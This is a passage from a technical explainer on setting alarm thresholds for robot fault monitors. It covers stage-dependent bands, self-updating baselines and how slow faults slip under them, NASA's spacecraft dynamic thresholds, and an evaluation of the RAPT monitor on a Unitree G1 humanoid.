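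The guarantee in *Robot-WATCHDOG* is only approximate, because the formula for the width leaves out the $+1$. In the tests, the detector flagged between 0.2% and 3% of normal time steps at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%, and 10% to 15% at a nominal rate of 99%. These percentages can't show whether the bound held, because the nominal rate refers to episodes, and an episode counts as a false alarm if even one step exceeds the band. The paper nevertheless cites them as evidence that the nominal and actual rates differ.

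### Runs that are merely slow

A band that follows the clock relies on the same things happening at about the same time in every episode. Suppose the insertion in the example normally lasts from second 8 to second 10, and the arm then withdraws through free air. The limit is 10 during the insertion and 3 before and after it. In one episode, the robot drops the plug, has to pick it up again and starts the insertion a second late. Between seconds 8 and 9, the arm is still in free motion but the limit is already 10, so a fault that raises the score to 5 causes no alarm. Between seconds 10 and 11, the plug is still going in, with a normal score of about 8, but the limit has dropped to 3, so the monitor raises a false alarm.

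Including late runs in the calibration data widens the band around the transitions, which prevents this false alarm. If the timing varies a lot, though, the band becomes wide almost everywhere and loses its advantage over a constant threshold. *Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* recommends a constant threshold when the robot can complete a task in several ways with different timing.

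Episodes that last longer than any in the calibration data are also a problem, because there are no normal scores from which to calculate a limit for the extra time. *Robot-WATCHDOG* keeps using the last value of the band, which is practical, but that value may not suit what the robot is doing by then.

Engineers can replace the clock with a measure of progress. *ReAP* (Liu, Qing and colleagues, 2026) considers three versions: the time since the start, the share of the episode completed, and a fixed number of stages based on that share. Using the share lines up a slow run with a fast one if every stage slows down equally, but it doesn't help when one failed grasp causes the whole delay. While the robot is working, the length of the current episode is also still unknown, so the robot has to estimate the share from an expected length, and this estimate will be wrong for a slow run.

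Recognising the stage from the robot's own readings avoids these problems. *Task aware Dynamic Movement Primitives for failure detection and recovery* (2026) divides an insertion into approach, alignment and insertion, and trains a model on a demonstration in which a person has marked the stages. In one test, the alignment lasted from 17.00 to 32.80 seconds, and the model placed it between 16.36 and 32.34 seconds. A monitor using this model would switch limits about half a second early at each transition. This error is small compared with the delay from a failed grasp, which can set back the rest of the task by several seconds.

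### Faults that change the estimated stage

A monitor that estimates the stage from sensor readings has a different weakness, because a fault in those readings can change the estimate. Suppose that while the feeding robot's spoon is still on its way to someone's mouth, its force sensor sticks at a value that is normal when the spoon is in the mouth. The encoder uses the force to calculate the state $\mathbf{z}$, so it may place the robot in the wrong stage. The function $f$ then predicts the high score that is normal in that stage, and the threshold rises when it should be low.

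In the two-stage example, a fault that raises the score in free motion from 2 to 5 exceeds the limit of 3. If the same fault makes the monitor wrongly register the start of the insertion, the limit rises to 10 and the monitor misses the fault. Park and colleagues did not test this case, since none of their 12 types of anomaly was a broken sensor. The other 14 signals might have kept the estimate close to the correct stage, but a network that relied heavily on the force signal would be vulnerable to this error.

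A broken force sensor can distort an estimate of the stage based on its readings, but it cannot change the time on a clock. The robot's control program can also provide the stage directly if it works through separate steps, such as approaching, inserting and withdrawing. Comparing the estimated stage with the clock or the program would reveal an insertion that seems to begin while the arm is still far from the socket. A time limit for each stage would detect when a robot stays in a busy stage, with its loose threshold, for much longer than usual.

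Even when the monitor identifies the stage correctly, a high limit can hide a real problem. *CoTacWAM* (2026) points out that a plug meets strong resistance both when it is fully inserted and when it is jammed against the front of the socket, so the force at one moment cannot distinguish the two cases. The paper's detector also uses the recent history of forces and movements to judge whether the plug is making progress. It raises an alarm only if its score stays above a task-specific threshold for some time, so a brief peak in force does not stop the robot. However, the detector was trained on recordings in which people had labelled contact and motion events, and these take more work to prepare than ordinary nominal data.

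## Thresholds that update themselves during operation

A robot's normal readings change over months of use, and sometimes within a single day, as gears wear, grease thickens in the cold, sensors age and the surroundings change. Engineers call this slow change drift. Constant and task-dependent thresholds both come from nominal data recorded before deployment, so neither accounts for drift.

In the shoulder joint example, the monitor raised an alarm at a residual of 0.4 A. If the residuals are Gaussian, a healthy joint exceeds that limit in about one check in 16,000. If cold grease adds 0.3 A to the current, it exceeds the limit in 16% of checks.

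For long deployments, Ward and colleagues recommend recalibrating or refitting the monitor. With a self-updating threshold, the software does this automatically, using data from the robot at work to adjust either the threshold or the model of normal readings. The danger is that the robot may have a fault while the software is learning from it.

### A robot that hangs from four cables

*Adaptive Gaussian Mixture Models-Based Anomaly Detection for Under-Constrained Cable-Driven Parallel Robots* (Garrido, Silva-Muñiz and colleagues, 2025) compares the same monitor with and without updates. The robot is a platform hanging from four cables, each wound by a motor. When the platform stops to pick up or put down a load, a gust of wind can push it sideways and spoil the grip. The monitor has to detect the gust from the motor torques alone so that the robot can wait.

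It works as follows:

1. The monitor reads the torques of the four motors 100 times a second and puts five successive readings together, which gives 20 numbers.
2. During a few calm seconds at the start, it fits a Gaussian mixture to these numbers. This model describes normal readings as one or more bell-shaped clusters.
3. It calculates the Mahalanobis distance from each new set of numbers to the nearest cluster. The threshold is the largest distance during the calm start.
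4. It averages the distance over about one second and raises an alarm if the average exceeds the threshold.
5. If the average is between 75% and 100% of the threshold, the monitor concludes that normal readings have drifted. It then fits the mixture again, using the latest readings that did not raise an alarm.

The researchers hung a 1 kg weight and a metal sail from the platform and blew on it with a fan. They ran 14 tests, most of them 12 hours long, with the fan at various strengths. The table gives averages over the tests, as shares of the time with and without wind:

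| Monitor | Windy time flagged | Calm time recognised as normal |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed threshold on motor power | 29.6% | 60.2% |
| Gaussian mixture, no updates | 100% | 53.8% |
| Gaussian mixture, with updates | 100% | 95.4% |

The mixture without updates flagged all the wind partly because it was so often in alarm anyway. In one 10-hour test it recognised only 0.2% of the calm time as normal, compared with 99.7% for the version with updates. In a 12-hour test without any wind, the figures were 15.1% and 100%. The researchers had let the motors warm up first and kept the laboratory at about 20 °C, so even these controlled conditions did not prevent drift. (The power threshold did slightly worse than the table suggests, because its average counts the windless test as 100% detection. Without that test, it flagged 24% of the windy time.)

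The updating monitor's false alarms came mostly from two tests, in which it recognised 72.7% and 76.0% of the calm time as calm, compared with an average of 99% in the other twelve. In the worst test, the wind left the platform unstable for a while, which delayed the next update.

These results are good evidence that updates help with drift. They don't cover the harder case of an anomaly that grows slowly, because every anomaly in the tests began suddenly, when somebody switched on a fan. A force that grew slowly enough would first bring the distance into the range from 75% to 100%, and the monitor would fit its model to that force. Setting the lower end of this range anywhere from 50% to 95% made little difference in the tests, but it might matter for a fault that grows slowly.

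### How a slow fault stays below the threshold

A simpler self-updating monitor shows exactly how slow is slow enough. It keeps a moving baseline, which is a running average of the readings:

$$b_t = (1-L)\,b_{t-1} + L\,x_t.$$

Here $x_t$ is the new reading, $b_{t-1}$ is the previous baseline and $L$ is the learning rate, a small number that sets how much each reading shifts the baseline. The monitor raises an alarm when the gap $d_t = x_t - b_{t-1}$ is larger than a tolerance $T$.

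Suppose the baseline has settled and the readings then start to rise by $r$ at every step. Two things happen to the gap between one step and the next. The baseline moves up by $L d_t$, which closes part of the gap, and the reading moves up by $r$, which opens it again:

$$d_{t+1} = (1-L)\,d_t + r.$$

The gap stops growing when these two changes cancel, so that $L d = r$. It starts at $r$ and approaches this final value from below:

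$$d_t = \frac{r}{L}\left(1-(1-L)^t\right) \rightarrow \frac{r}{L}.$$

The monitor therefore never raises an alarm if $r/L \le T$, or

$$r \le L\,T.$$

This condition does not include the total rise, so a fault can grow without limit as long as it adds no more than $LT$ per step.

If a monitor reads a motor's temperature once a second, with $L = 0.001$ and a tolerance of 5 degrees, the critical speed is 0.005 degrees a second, or 18 degrees an hour. At that speed, a motor that starts at 40 °C reaches 94 °C after three hours, and the gap is still just under 5 degrees, so the monitor raises no alarm. A fixed limit of 80 °C would raise an alarm after 2 hours and 13 minutes.

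A slightly faster rise does raise an alarm, but late. At 20 degrees an hour, the gap takes 38 minutes to reach 5 degrees, and the motor warms by 13 degrees in that time. Lowering $L$ to 0.0001 reduces the critical speed to 1.8 degrees an hour. The monitor would then also raise an alarm when a healthy motor warms by 3 degrees an hour on a summer morning.

Sudden faults cause a different problem. Suppose the motor's temperature reading jumps by 10 degrees and stays there. The monitor raises an alarm at once, but the baseline keeps moving towards the new readings. After $k$ seconds the gap is $10 \times 0.999^k$, which falls to 5 degrees when

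$$k = \frac{\ln 2}{-\ln 0.999} \approx 693.$$

The alarm clears itself in less than 12 minutes, although the fault is still there. A technician who arrives after 15 minutes sees no alarm unless the software latches it, which means keeping it on until somebody resets it.

### NASA's dynamic thresholds

A monitor can also calculate its threshold from recent prediction errors. The best-known version comes from Hundman, Constantinou and colleagues (2018) at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, in *Detecting Spacecraft Anomalies Using LSTMs and Nonparametric Dynamic Thresholding*. Engineers there watch thousands of channels of data from each spacecraft. Most spacecraft monitors use fixed limits, which experts have to set and revise by hand.

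The researchers trained a separate LSTM network for each channel to predict its next value from earlier values and from the commands sent to the spacecraft. They smoothed the prediction errors and looked at the last 2,100 of them, which covered 35 hours. The threshold is the mean $\mu$ of these errors plus some number of standard deviations $\sigma$. The monitor tries every multiple from 2.5 to 10 in steps of 0.5 and chooses the one that gives the highest value of

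$$\frac{\Delta\mu/\mu + \Delta\sigma/\sigma}{n_a + n_s^2}.$$

$\Delta\mu$ and $\Delta\sigma$ are the amounts by which the mean and standard deviation fall when the errors above the threshold are left out. $n_a$ is the number of those errors, and $n_s$ is the number of separate periods in which they occur. The rule therefore favours a threshold that isolates a few large errors in one or two short periods.

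This method always selects a threshold, even if the errors contain only ordinary noise. A second step, called pruning, removes weak candidates. In the paper's example, the largest errors in two suspicious periods are 0.01396 and 0.01072, and the largest normal error is 0.00994. The drop from the first value to the second is 23%, and the drop from the second to the third is 7%. With a minimum drop of 10%, the first period remains an anomaly and the second is reclassified as normal.

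The test used 105 anomalies from 82 channels, which the researchers found by going through incident reports for the SMAP satellite and the Curiosity rover on Mars:

| Threshold | Anomalies detected | Alarms that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Dynamic, with pruning | 80.0% | 87.5% |
| Dynamic, without pruning | 84.8% | 48.9% |
| Gaussian, strict setting | 66.7% | 87.5% |
| Gaussian, looser setting | 71.4% | 75.8% |

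The Gaussian thresholds assume that recent errors follow a bell curve, and a statistical test rejected that assumption for every channel. With the dynamic threshold and pruning, the monitor detected 85.5% of the satellite's anomalies but only 69.4% of the rover's, because a rover's activities vary more and the short training recordings did not include all of them.

The reported share of correct alarms is higher than it would be in operation, as Hundman and colleagues point out. They tested only channels with a known anomaly, and only about five days around each anomaly. A working monitor also has to process all the channels and weeks without anomalies, which can add false alarms but no correct ones. When SMAP's engineers tried the system on more than 700 channels, false alarms were a major obstacle to adopting it. The anomalies in the test were also fairly easy to detect. By the researchers'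 classification, 59% were of a kind that well-chosen fixed limits would probably catch.

The method has the same weakness as a moving baseline. If a fault raises all the errors in a channel for more than 35 hours, it also raises their mean and standard deviation, and the threshold rises with them. In the SMAP trial, the team retrained the networks every three days, so a fault that took weeks to develop could enter the training data.

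### Keeping the false alarm rate constant

NASA's rule does not aim for any particular false alarm rate. Adaptive conformal methods do. The simplest one changes the threshold $q$ after every check:

$$q_{t+1} = q_t + g\,(e_t - \alpha).$$

Here $e_t$ is 1 if the check raised an alarm and 0 otherwise, $\alpha$ is the target alarm rate, and the gain $g$ sets the step size. With $\alpha = 1\%$ and $g = 0.05$, every alarm raises the threshold by 0.0495 and every check without an alarm lowers it by 0.0005. The threshold stays level only when one check in 100 raises an alarm. If drift raises the scores, the extra alarms push the threshold up until the rate is back at 1%.

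Unlike the ordinary conformal threshold, this rule does not need new data to resemble the calibration data. *Safety Monitoring for Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems in Out-of-Distribution Scenarios*, a 2025 paper on machines controlled by learned software, combines an adaptive threshold with a predictor that keeps learning, and its guarantee holds however much the data change.

However, the rule controls the rate of all alarms, including the correct ones. In *The Price of Self-Calibration*, Atarmla (2026) calculated that a fault that raises every score by $\delta$ and then stays constant causes about $\delta/g$ extra alarms in total. After that, the alarm rate returns to its target even if the fault continues. With a gain $g$ of 0.05, a fault that adds 2 to every score causes about 40 extra alarms.

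If the same fault develops over 20,000 checks, it still causes 40 extra alarms, but they are spread over the whole period. The alarm rate rises from 1% to 1.2%, and hardly anyone would notice.

The threshold itself is a better clue. The number of extra alarms in any period equals the distance the threshold has moved, divided by the gain, so engineers can record the threshold once an hour and see that it has risen by 2. Engineers who count alarms instead need Atarmla's formula for the normal variation in the count, because the updates keep the count much closer to its target than chance would. With scores in standard deviations, distinguishing an alarm rate of 1.2% from 1% takes about 4,100 checks with this formula and about 22,000 with ordinary counting statistics. Neither method shows whether a fault or harmless drift has moved the threshold.

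Atarmla also proves a limit that applies to every monitor. Suppose a monitor has to accept harmless temperature changes of up to 3 degrees an hour in either direction. On a cool evening, a healthy motor's temperature falls by 3 degrees an hour. A fault that adds 6 degrees an hour makes it rise by 3, just as a healthy motor's temperature does on a warm morning. The readings are identical, so a monitor that receives only these readings can't raise the alarm more often for the fault than for the warm morning. In general, tolerating drift up to a certain speed can hide faults that grow up to twice as fast. Measuring the air temperature as well would remove the ambiguity in this example.

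### Learning only from successful runs

*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (Jadhav, Beriwala and colleagues, 2026) reduces the problem by changing the threshold only after successful episodes. The system monitors robot arms controlled by learned policies. After each episode, the only outside information it receives is whether the robot completed the task. Any alarm in a successful episode was false, so only these episodes can be used to measure the false alarm rate.

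The target was a false alarm in 10% of successful episodes. In simulations with dimmer light, recoloured objects, a displaced camera and worn parts, the average false alarm rate in each group of tests was between 8.2% and 8.9%. It rose to between 19% and 37% when the light and the objects changed together. Successes were rarer in those tests, so the threshold had fewer chances to adjust.

In one group of tests, the researchers also tried updating after every episode:

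| Threshold changes after | False alarms, per successful episode | Failures detected |
|---|---|---|
| Successful episodes only | 8.2% | 94.1% |
| Every episode | 0.5% | 29.4% |

The second row follows from the rule. If a third of all episodes fail and the rule allows alarms in only 10% of episodes, at most 30% of the failed episodes can have an alarm.

Changing the threshold does not help if a monitor's scores no longer separate failures from successes. In recordings of real arms, the AUROC of a monitor that did not learn fell from 0.62 to 0.54 after the arm switched to another task or control program. Jadhav and colleagues therefore also refitted the last layer of the network after each episode, which raised the AUROC after the switch to 0.66. But before the switch, when there was nothing new to learn, refitting gave a lower AUROC, 0.56 compared with 0.62 for the monitor that did not learn.

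The method needs the outcome of each episode, but if the robot stops at every alarm, nobody can tell whether the stopped episodes would have succeeded. The researchers avoided this problem because their monitor did not stop the robot. They had only five calibration episodes for each real task, too few to set a 10% threshold, so their false alarm rates come entirely from simulation.

Another approach keeps all the past scores but gives the most relevant ones more weight. *Adaptive Conformal Anomaly Detection with Time Series Foundation Models for Signal Monitoring* (Martinez Gil, O'Donncha and colleagues, 2026) describes a method that learns these weights while the monitor is running. The method's bound on false alarms loosens as the heavily weighted scores become less like the new ones. Forgetting old scores quickly can also leave too little total weight to set a low false alarm rate. For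 a rate of 1%, the weights, each between 0 and 1, have to add up to at least 99, the equivalent of 99 fully relevant scores. Ideally, those scores should come from a healthy machine, but a monitor on a working robot has to run without confirmation that the robot was healthy.

### Telling drift from a fault

Some recent methods try to recognise drift from the pattern of the readings. *Adaptive Anomaly Detection in the Presence of Concept Drift*, by Park, Chiang and Milani (2025), describes a system called AnDri that keeps a list of normal patterns. It switches each pattern on or off depending on how often it has occurred recently. When new readings fit no known pattern, AnDri looks for a large enough group of similar readings in the recent data. If it finds one, it adds the group to the list as a new normal pattern. Otherwise it reports an anomaly.

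This works if faults are rare and irregular. But a gear with a chipped tooth produces the same disturbance on every turn, and those disturbances could easily form such a group. The paper acknowledges that recurring anomalies can look like the start of a new normal pattern.

*MORA* (Mou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) avoids updates altogether, because a wrong update can make the model treat an anomaly as normal. Its network reconstructs the latest readings twice, once from a short stretch of data and once from a longer one. If the longer stretch gives a smaller error, the monitor subtracts part of the difference from the anomaly score; otherwise it leaves the score unchanged. For example, if the errors are 9 and 2 and the network sets the share at 80%, the score falls from 9 to $9 - 0.8 \times 7 = 3.4$.

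Using a longer history assumes that drift fits the pattern of earlier readings and an anomaly does not. Sudden faults often do break the pattern. But a motor that has been getting steadily hotter for hours also fits it, so a detector that uses the longer history may mistake the overheating for drift and miss the same fault that a moving baseline misses.

Information from outside the readings helps more. Lu, Lu and colleagues (2025) prove in *Autonomous Concept Drift Threshold Determination* that the best changing threshold is at least as good as the best fixed one. This result is modest, because a fixed threshold is just a changing one that stays the same. The hard part is finding the right changes. After an alarm, their method runs three models side by side, one assuming that the alarm was late, one that it was on time and one that it was false. It then adjusts the threshold according to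 which model predicts best. On a set of airline data, this cut alarms from 36 to 3 and raised accuracy from 48.6% to 58.3%. But measuring accuracy requires the correct answers, which a robot monitoring its own motors rarely has.

### Safeguards

Engineers can make a self-updating monitor safer by restricting what it may learn. The table tests each restriction on the motor example in three cases: a fault that heats the motor by 18 degrees an hour, a fault that adds 10 degrees at once, and a healthy motor that warms by 2 degrees an hour during an eight-hour shift. In each case, the motor starts at 40 °C and the alarms do not latch.

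| Safeguard | Slow fault: time to alarm | Sudden fault: how long the alarm lasts | Healthy motor |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | never | 693 seconds | no alarm |
| Fixed limit of 80 °C | 2 h 13 min | 693 seconds | no alarm |
| No learning during an alarm | never | until repair or reset | no alarm |
| Learning only while the gap is under 2 degrees | 19 min | until repair or reset | no alarm |
| Second, slower baseline | 51 min | 693 seconds | no alarm |
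| New baseline only after a check | 17 min | until repair or reset | 3 false alarms |

A fixed limit on the temperature itself is the simplest safeguard, and it catches a slow fault before the motor overheats. Engineers can also limit the baseline. If they cap it at 55 °C, the monitor raises an alarm once the motor passes 60 °C, which takes 67 minutes. Such limits have to allow for the hottest healthy motor on the hottest day, so they miss a fault that raises the temperature slowly enough from 40 °C to 55 °C. Engineers can limit a moving threshold in the same way.

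A monitor can stop updating its baseline during an alarm. If the baseline is 40 °C when the reading suddenly jumps, it stays at 40 °C and the alarm stays on. Latching the alarm until someone resets it is not enough, because the baseline would keep adapting to the fault and the monitor would treat the faulty readings as normal after the reset. Stopping the updates does not help with slow faults, which never trigger an alarm. It can also leave a healthy robot in permanent alarm, for example after a move to a much warmer room.

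Stopping the baseline's learning earlier works better. Suppose the baseline learns only while the gap is smaller than 2 degrees. At 18 degrees an hour, the gap reaches 2 degrees after 8.5 minutes. The baseline then stays fixed, and the temperature takes another 10 minutes to move 5 degrees away from it. The critical speed falls from 18 to 7.2 degrees an hour, but harmless warming above that speed now causes alarms too. The cable robot's monitor instead updated only when the score was close to the threshold, which avoids unnecessary updates but means that the monitor learns from its most suspicious readings.

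A second baseline that adapts more slowly catches the slow fault when the motor is at 55 °C. The table assumes a learning rate of 0.00001 for this baseline, which takes more than a day to adjust, and a tolerance of 15 degrees. The tolerance has to be wide because the baseline hardly follows the normal change between day and night. Adding baselines lowers the critical speed but never removes it. The formula for the critical speed still applies, and here it gives 0.54 degrees an hour. Neither baseline detects a fault that adds half a degree an hour, which takes the motor from 40 °C to 88 °C in four days.

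**Recalibration after a check.** The last safeguard keeps the baseline fixed until a person or a trusted reference sensor has confirmed that nothing is wrong. It is the only one in the table that leaves no critical speed, because every change to the baseline needs approval. It also causes the most work, because the healthy motor moves 5 degrees from its approved baseline every two and a half hours and somebody has to investigate each time.

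A reference sensor reduces that work and provides information that the first sensor cannot. Klymenko (2026), in *Distinguishing Process Change, Instrument Fault and Data-Path Corruption in Streaming Telemetry*, proves that a steadily growing sensor error can produce the same readings as a steady change in the measured quantity. In simulations of a water tank and a heated vessel, a monitor with one channel attributed only 2 of the 207 sensor drifts it detected to the sensor. With a second channel that measured the quantity's actual rate of change, it attributed 198 of the 213 it detected to the sensor.

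The check also has to cover the motor. If a second thermometer confirms that the motor is at 60 °C, the first thermometer is working, but the motor may still have a failing bearing. Before approving a new baseline, the technician should find out whether 60 °C is normal for the motor's load and the weather.

### Three kinds of threshold compared

The table compares fixed and task-dependent thresholds with a self-updating one that has none of these safeguards.

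| Situation | Fixed | Task-dependent | Self-updating |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, sudden fault | Catches it | Catches it | Catches it, but the alarm may clear itself |
| Small fault in a quiet stage of the task | Often misses it | Usually catches it | Often misses it, unless it also follows the stage |
| Slow fault that becomes large | Catches it once it passes the limit | Catches it, often earlier in quiet stages | Misses it if it grows slowly enough |
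| Slow fault that stays small | Misses it | May catch it in quiet stages | Usually misses it |
| Fault that keeps coming back | Catches it each time if it is large enough | Catches it each time if it exceeds that stage's limit | May learn it as normal |
| Faulty reading that changes the estimated stage | Limit stays the same | May miss it because the limit rises | Limit stays the same, unless it also follows the stage |
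| Harmless drift | More and more false alarms, or missed faults | More and more false alarms, or missed faults | Few false alarms if the drift is slow |
| Fault already present in the nominal data | Usually misses it | Usually misses it | Usually misses it |

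## A complete monitor on a walking humanoid

RAPT is a monitor for the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot with 29 motorised joints. It learns only from data on normal operation and uses fixed thresholds. In *RAPT* (2026), Munn, Tidd and colleagues tested it in simulation and on a real robot, where it caught 56 of 63 anomalous runs and raised one false alarm in 15 normal ones. These are good results for a humanoid, but if anomalies are very rare in ordinary use, nearly all of the alarms could still be false.

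The G1's policy is a neural network that learned to move in simulation. Friction, delays and sensor noise are never quite the same on a real robot as in simulation, so the policy may keep issuing commands that no longer suit the situation. A robot on two legs can fall within about a second, so RAPT checks the readings 50 times a second. Each check takes 1.63 milliseconds of the 20 available.

### Nominal data from a simulator

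A simulator can supply as much nominal data as engineers want, and they can be sure the simulated robot has no worn joints. RAPT was trained on about 1.2 million time steps per task, or six to seven hours of movement, according to Munn, Tidd and colleagues' *RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark* (2026), the dataset released with the paper. The walking data have 96 channels and the dancing data have 154.

Like the feeding robot's monitor, the model is a recurrent network (one with a memory of earlier readings) that outputs a mean and a variance for every channel. The anomaly score is also the same, the negative log-likelihood of the actual readings. The feeding robot's monitor added it up over all channels. RAPT also keeps the channels separate and raises an alarm if the readings fail any of these checks:

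- **Per-channel gate.** Each channel has its own threshold, which is its highest score in the calibration data plus five standard deviations.
- **Global gate.** The score for all channels together has a threshold equal to the average calibration maximum plus three standard deviations.
- **Range check.** The readings themselves have to stay within fixed limits, for example on joint angles and on how far the body tilts.

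The per-channel gate is needed because averaging can hide a fault in a single channel. Suppose the 96 channels are independent and Gaussian, so that the squared error divided by the predicted variance averages 1 on a healthy robot. If a fault raises this ratio to 30 in one channel, the average over all channels rises only to $125/96 \approx 1.3$. About 2.5% of normal checks exceed 1.3, so a threshold there would cause more than one false alarm a second. A threshold of 30 on the worst channel would cause one about every 80 minutes.

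The global gate is better suited to catching a disturbance that affects every channel slightly. If all the errors grow by a third, the average rises to about 1.8, which is as rare on a healthy robot as a value of 30 in the worst channel. The global gate would catch this almost at once, while the per-channel gate would take about five seconds, and the robot could have fallen by then.

Munn and colleagues trained 48 versions of the model with different combinations of seven design choices to find out which mattered. The choice between using the worst channel and using the average over channels made the largest difference. At a false alarm rate of 0.5% per episode, versions that used the worst channel detected 54.3% of anomalous episodes on average, compared with 40.0% for those that used the average. Predicting a variance as well as a mean made the second-largest difference, with 53.4% detected,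 compared with 43.1% when the model predicted only a mean. Predicting the next reading and reconstructing the current one worked about equally well on average, although prediction was better for walking and reconstruction was better for the other tasks.

### Calibrating on the real robot

The researchers kept the same network when they moved RAPT from the simulator to a real G1, but recalculated the thresholds from three normal runs of about one minute each.

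For example, suppose a knee channel's highest score in simulation is 8, with a standard deviation of 0.8, which puts the threshold at 12. The real knee has more friction, so its score reaches 15 on a healthy robot, with a standard deviation of 1.2. The simulated threshold would cause false alarms during ordinary steps. Calibrating on the real robot raises the threshold to 21, which stops the false alarms, but a fault that brings the score to 18 now goes unnoticed. Recovering the lost sensitivity would take a better simulator or retraining on real data, not a longer recording.

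Calibrating on the real robot can also hide a fault that is already there. During setup, RAPT flagged wrist controllers that the researchers had tuned too weakly, an error the range check had missed. If the controllers had been tuned that way during the calibration runs, RAPT would probably not have flagged them with the new thresholds.

Three runs are also too few for the conformal rule to guarantee a false alarm rate below 25% per run. The margin of five standard deviations presumably brings the actual rate well below that, but the method provides no estimate of how far.

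### Tests in simulation

The simulated tests covered walking at commanded speeds, two dances and throwing an object. The researchers ran 4,096 copies of the robot at once and disturbed half of them. The 15 kinds of disturbance included sensors that drifted, froze or dropped to zero, channels in the wrong order, delayed readings, changed motor behaviour, pushes and altered ground friction.

They compared RAPT with four other monitors trained on the same data: an LSTM-VAE of the kind used on the feeding robot; PatchAD, a neural network for time series; Isolation Forest, which looks for readings that a few random splits can separate from the rest; and Deep SVDD, which learns to map normal readings close to a single point. The task columns give the share of anomalous episodes detected at a false alarm rate of 0.5% per episode:

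| Monitor | Throwing | Walking | First dance | Second dance | Average | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RAPT | 72% | 74% | 67% | 75% | 72% | 0.92 |
| LSTM-VAE | 30% | 36% | 44% | 42% | 38% | 0.77 |
| PatchAD | 14% | 16% | 17% | 16% | 16% | 0.73 |
| Isolation Forest | 24% | 34% | 42% | 38% | 34% | 0.69 |
| Deep SVDD | 29% | 31% | 41% | 37% | 34% | 0.67 |

All five monitors included the range check in this comparison. Without it, Isolation Forest's average fell to 18%, but RAPT's rose slightly, to 75%, because the range check's extra false alarms had lowered RAPT's average more than its extra detections had raised it.

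RAPT outperforms the other monitors by a large margin. However, the percentages measure how well its scores separate normal from anomalous episodes, and don't measure how well its thresholds work. The researchers found the 0.5% point using the scores of the normal test episodes, which an engineer setting a threshold in advance does not have.

That point can also depend on very few episodes. The second dance had only about 300 normal test episodes, and one or two near-falls determined the threshold, so the result was unstable. The team added 544 more episodes, bringing the total to 837, at which a 0.5% rate allows four false alarms instead of one. A smaller rerun on the released data gave 70% for both walking and the first dance, close to the original results, but only 63% for the second dance, compared with 75% in the paper.

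*RAPT G1 OOD Benchmark* also reports that changing the calibration formula alters the detection rate by less than one percentage point, but the test adjusts the overall threshold afterwards to reach 0.5%. Nobody makes that adjustment on a working robot, so the number of standard deviations in the formula directly affects how often the robot stops.

### What AUROC hides

PatchAD has a higher AUROC than Isolation Forest and Deep SVDD, but it detects less than half as many anomalies as either of them at a false alarm rate of 0.5%.

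This can happen because AUROC gives equal weight to every false alarm rate from 0% to 100%. For example, a monitor that scores every anomalous run above 95% of normal runs but below the other 5% has an AUROC of 0.95, yet it detects nothing at any false alarm rate below 5%. A second monitor scores 90% of anomalous runs above all normal runs, and scores the remaining 10% no differently from normal runs. Its AUROC is $0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.5$, which is also 0.95, but it detects 90% of anomalies with no false alarms.

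The amount of training data had a similar effect on RAPT. Using all the walking data instead of a quarter of it raised the AUROC only slightly, from 0.891 to 0.911, but raised the detection rate at 0.5% false alarms from 56.5% to 70.4%. These figures come from a single training run, and two normal episodes determine the threshold, so the exact gap is uncertain. Both dances showed the same pattern, with gains of 9 and 2 percentage points.

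### Seventy-eight runs on a real robot

On the real G1, Munn and colleagues recorded 63 anomalous runs and 15 normal ones. RAPT detected 56 of the anomalous runs, or 89%. If the runs are independent, the true detection rate for this mix of anomalies is probably between 78% and 95%.

The detection rate depends heavily on the mix of anomalies tested. The first version of the paper covered only 24 anomalous runs, with pushes, soft ground, added loads, different footwear and obstacles. RAPT's learned gates caught 16, the range check caught 15, and the two together caught 18, or 75%. The learned gates were better at catching contacts with walls and mild stumbles, which did not take any reading outside its range. The current version also includes motor failures, delays and sensor readings in the wrong order, some of which are probably easier to detect.

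Some of those detections could hardly have prevented a fall, because the fault destabilised the robot immediately. Several of the released anomalous recordings last only 1 to 22 time steps, at most 0.44 seconds. The recordings also don't mark when each fault started, so they can't be used to calculate the detection delay. The release contains 39 of the 63 anomalous runs and 11 of the 15 normal ones.

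The false alarm rate is much less certain than the detection rate. One false alarm in 15 runs is 6.7%, but a very different true rate could easily produce the same result. If the true rate were 0.17%, the chance of seeing at least one false alarm would be

$$1 - 0.9983^{15} \approx 2.5\%.$$

If the true rate were 32%, the chance of seeing no more than one would be

$$0.68^{15} + 15 \times 0.32 \times 0.68^{14} \approx 2.5\%.$$

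The 95% confidence interval therefore runs from 0.17% to 32%. Confirming a rate below 0.5% would take about 600 normal runs without a false alarm. At five minutes per run, that is 50 hours of walking.

This uncertainty matters because anomalies are rare in ordinary use, while they made up four fifths of the test. Suppose one run in 1,000 is anomalous. In 1,000 runs, a monitor with the measured rates raises about 67 false alarms and 0.89 real ones, or 75 false alarms for each real one. The share of alarms that are real is

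$$\frac{0.001 \times 56/63}{0.001 \times 56/63 + 0.999 \times 1/15} \approx 1.3\%.$$

The table repeats this calculation for other false alarm rates, with the same detection rate of 89%:

| False alarms, per normal run | False alarms in 1,000 runs | Alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|
| 0.17% (lower end of the interval) | 1.7 | 1 in 3 |
| 0.5% (the rate used in simulation) | 5 | 1 in 7 |
| 6.7% (measured) | 67 | 1 in 76 |
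| 32% (upper end of the interval) | 320 | 1 in 360 |

An operator could work with a monitor whose alarms are right one time in three, but most people would soon stop taking alarms seriously if only one in 76 were right. We can't tell from the 15 normal runs which kind of monitor RAPT is. Its precision in the test, 56 correct alarms out of 57, looks excellent only because the researchers disturbed the robot in most of the runs.

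### Per check, per episode and per hour

The meaning of a 0.5% false alarm rate depends on whether the researchers count episodes or individual checks. In the released walking data, an episode lasts at most 1,000 checks, or 20 seconds. If 0.5% of episodes contain a false alarm, a robot that walks continuously has one about every 67 minutes. If each check has a 0.5% chance of a false alarm, and the checks are independent, 99.3% of full-length episodes would contain at least one. Neighbouring checks are not independent, which lowers that figure, but it would still be far above 0.5%.

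Even a false-alarm rate per episode is hard to interpret when episodes differ in length. The released normal walks on the real robot last between 1.6 and 10.6 minutes. If false alarms occur at a steady rate and 1% of the shortest walks have one, about 6% of the longest walks will have one too. For a robot that works all day, false alarms per hour would be a more useful measure.

### When a fast alarm means little

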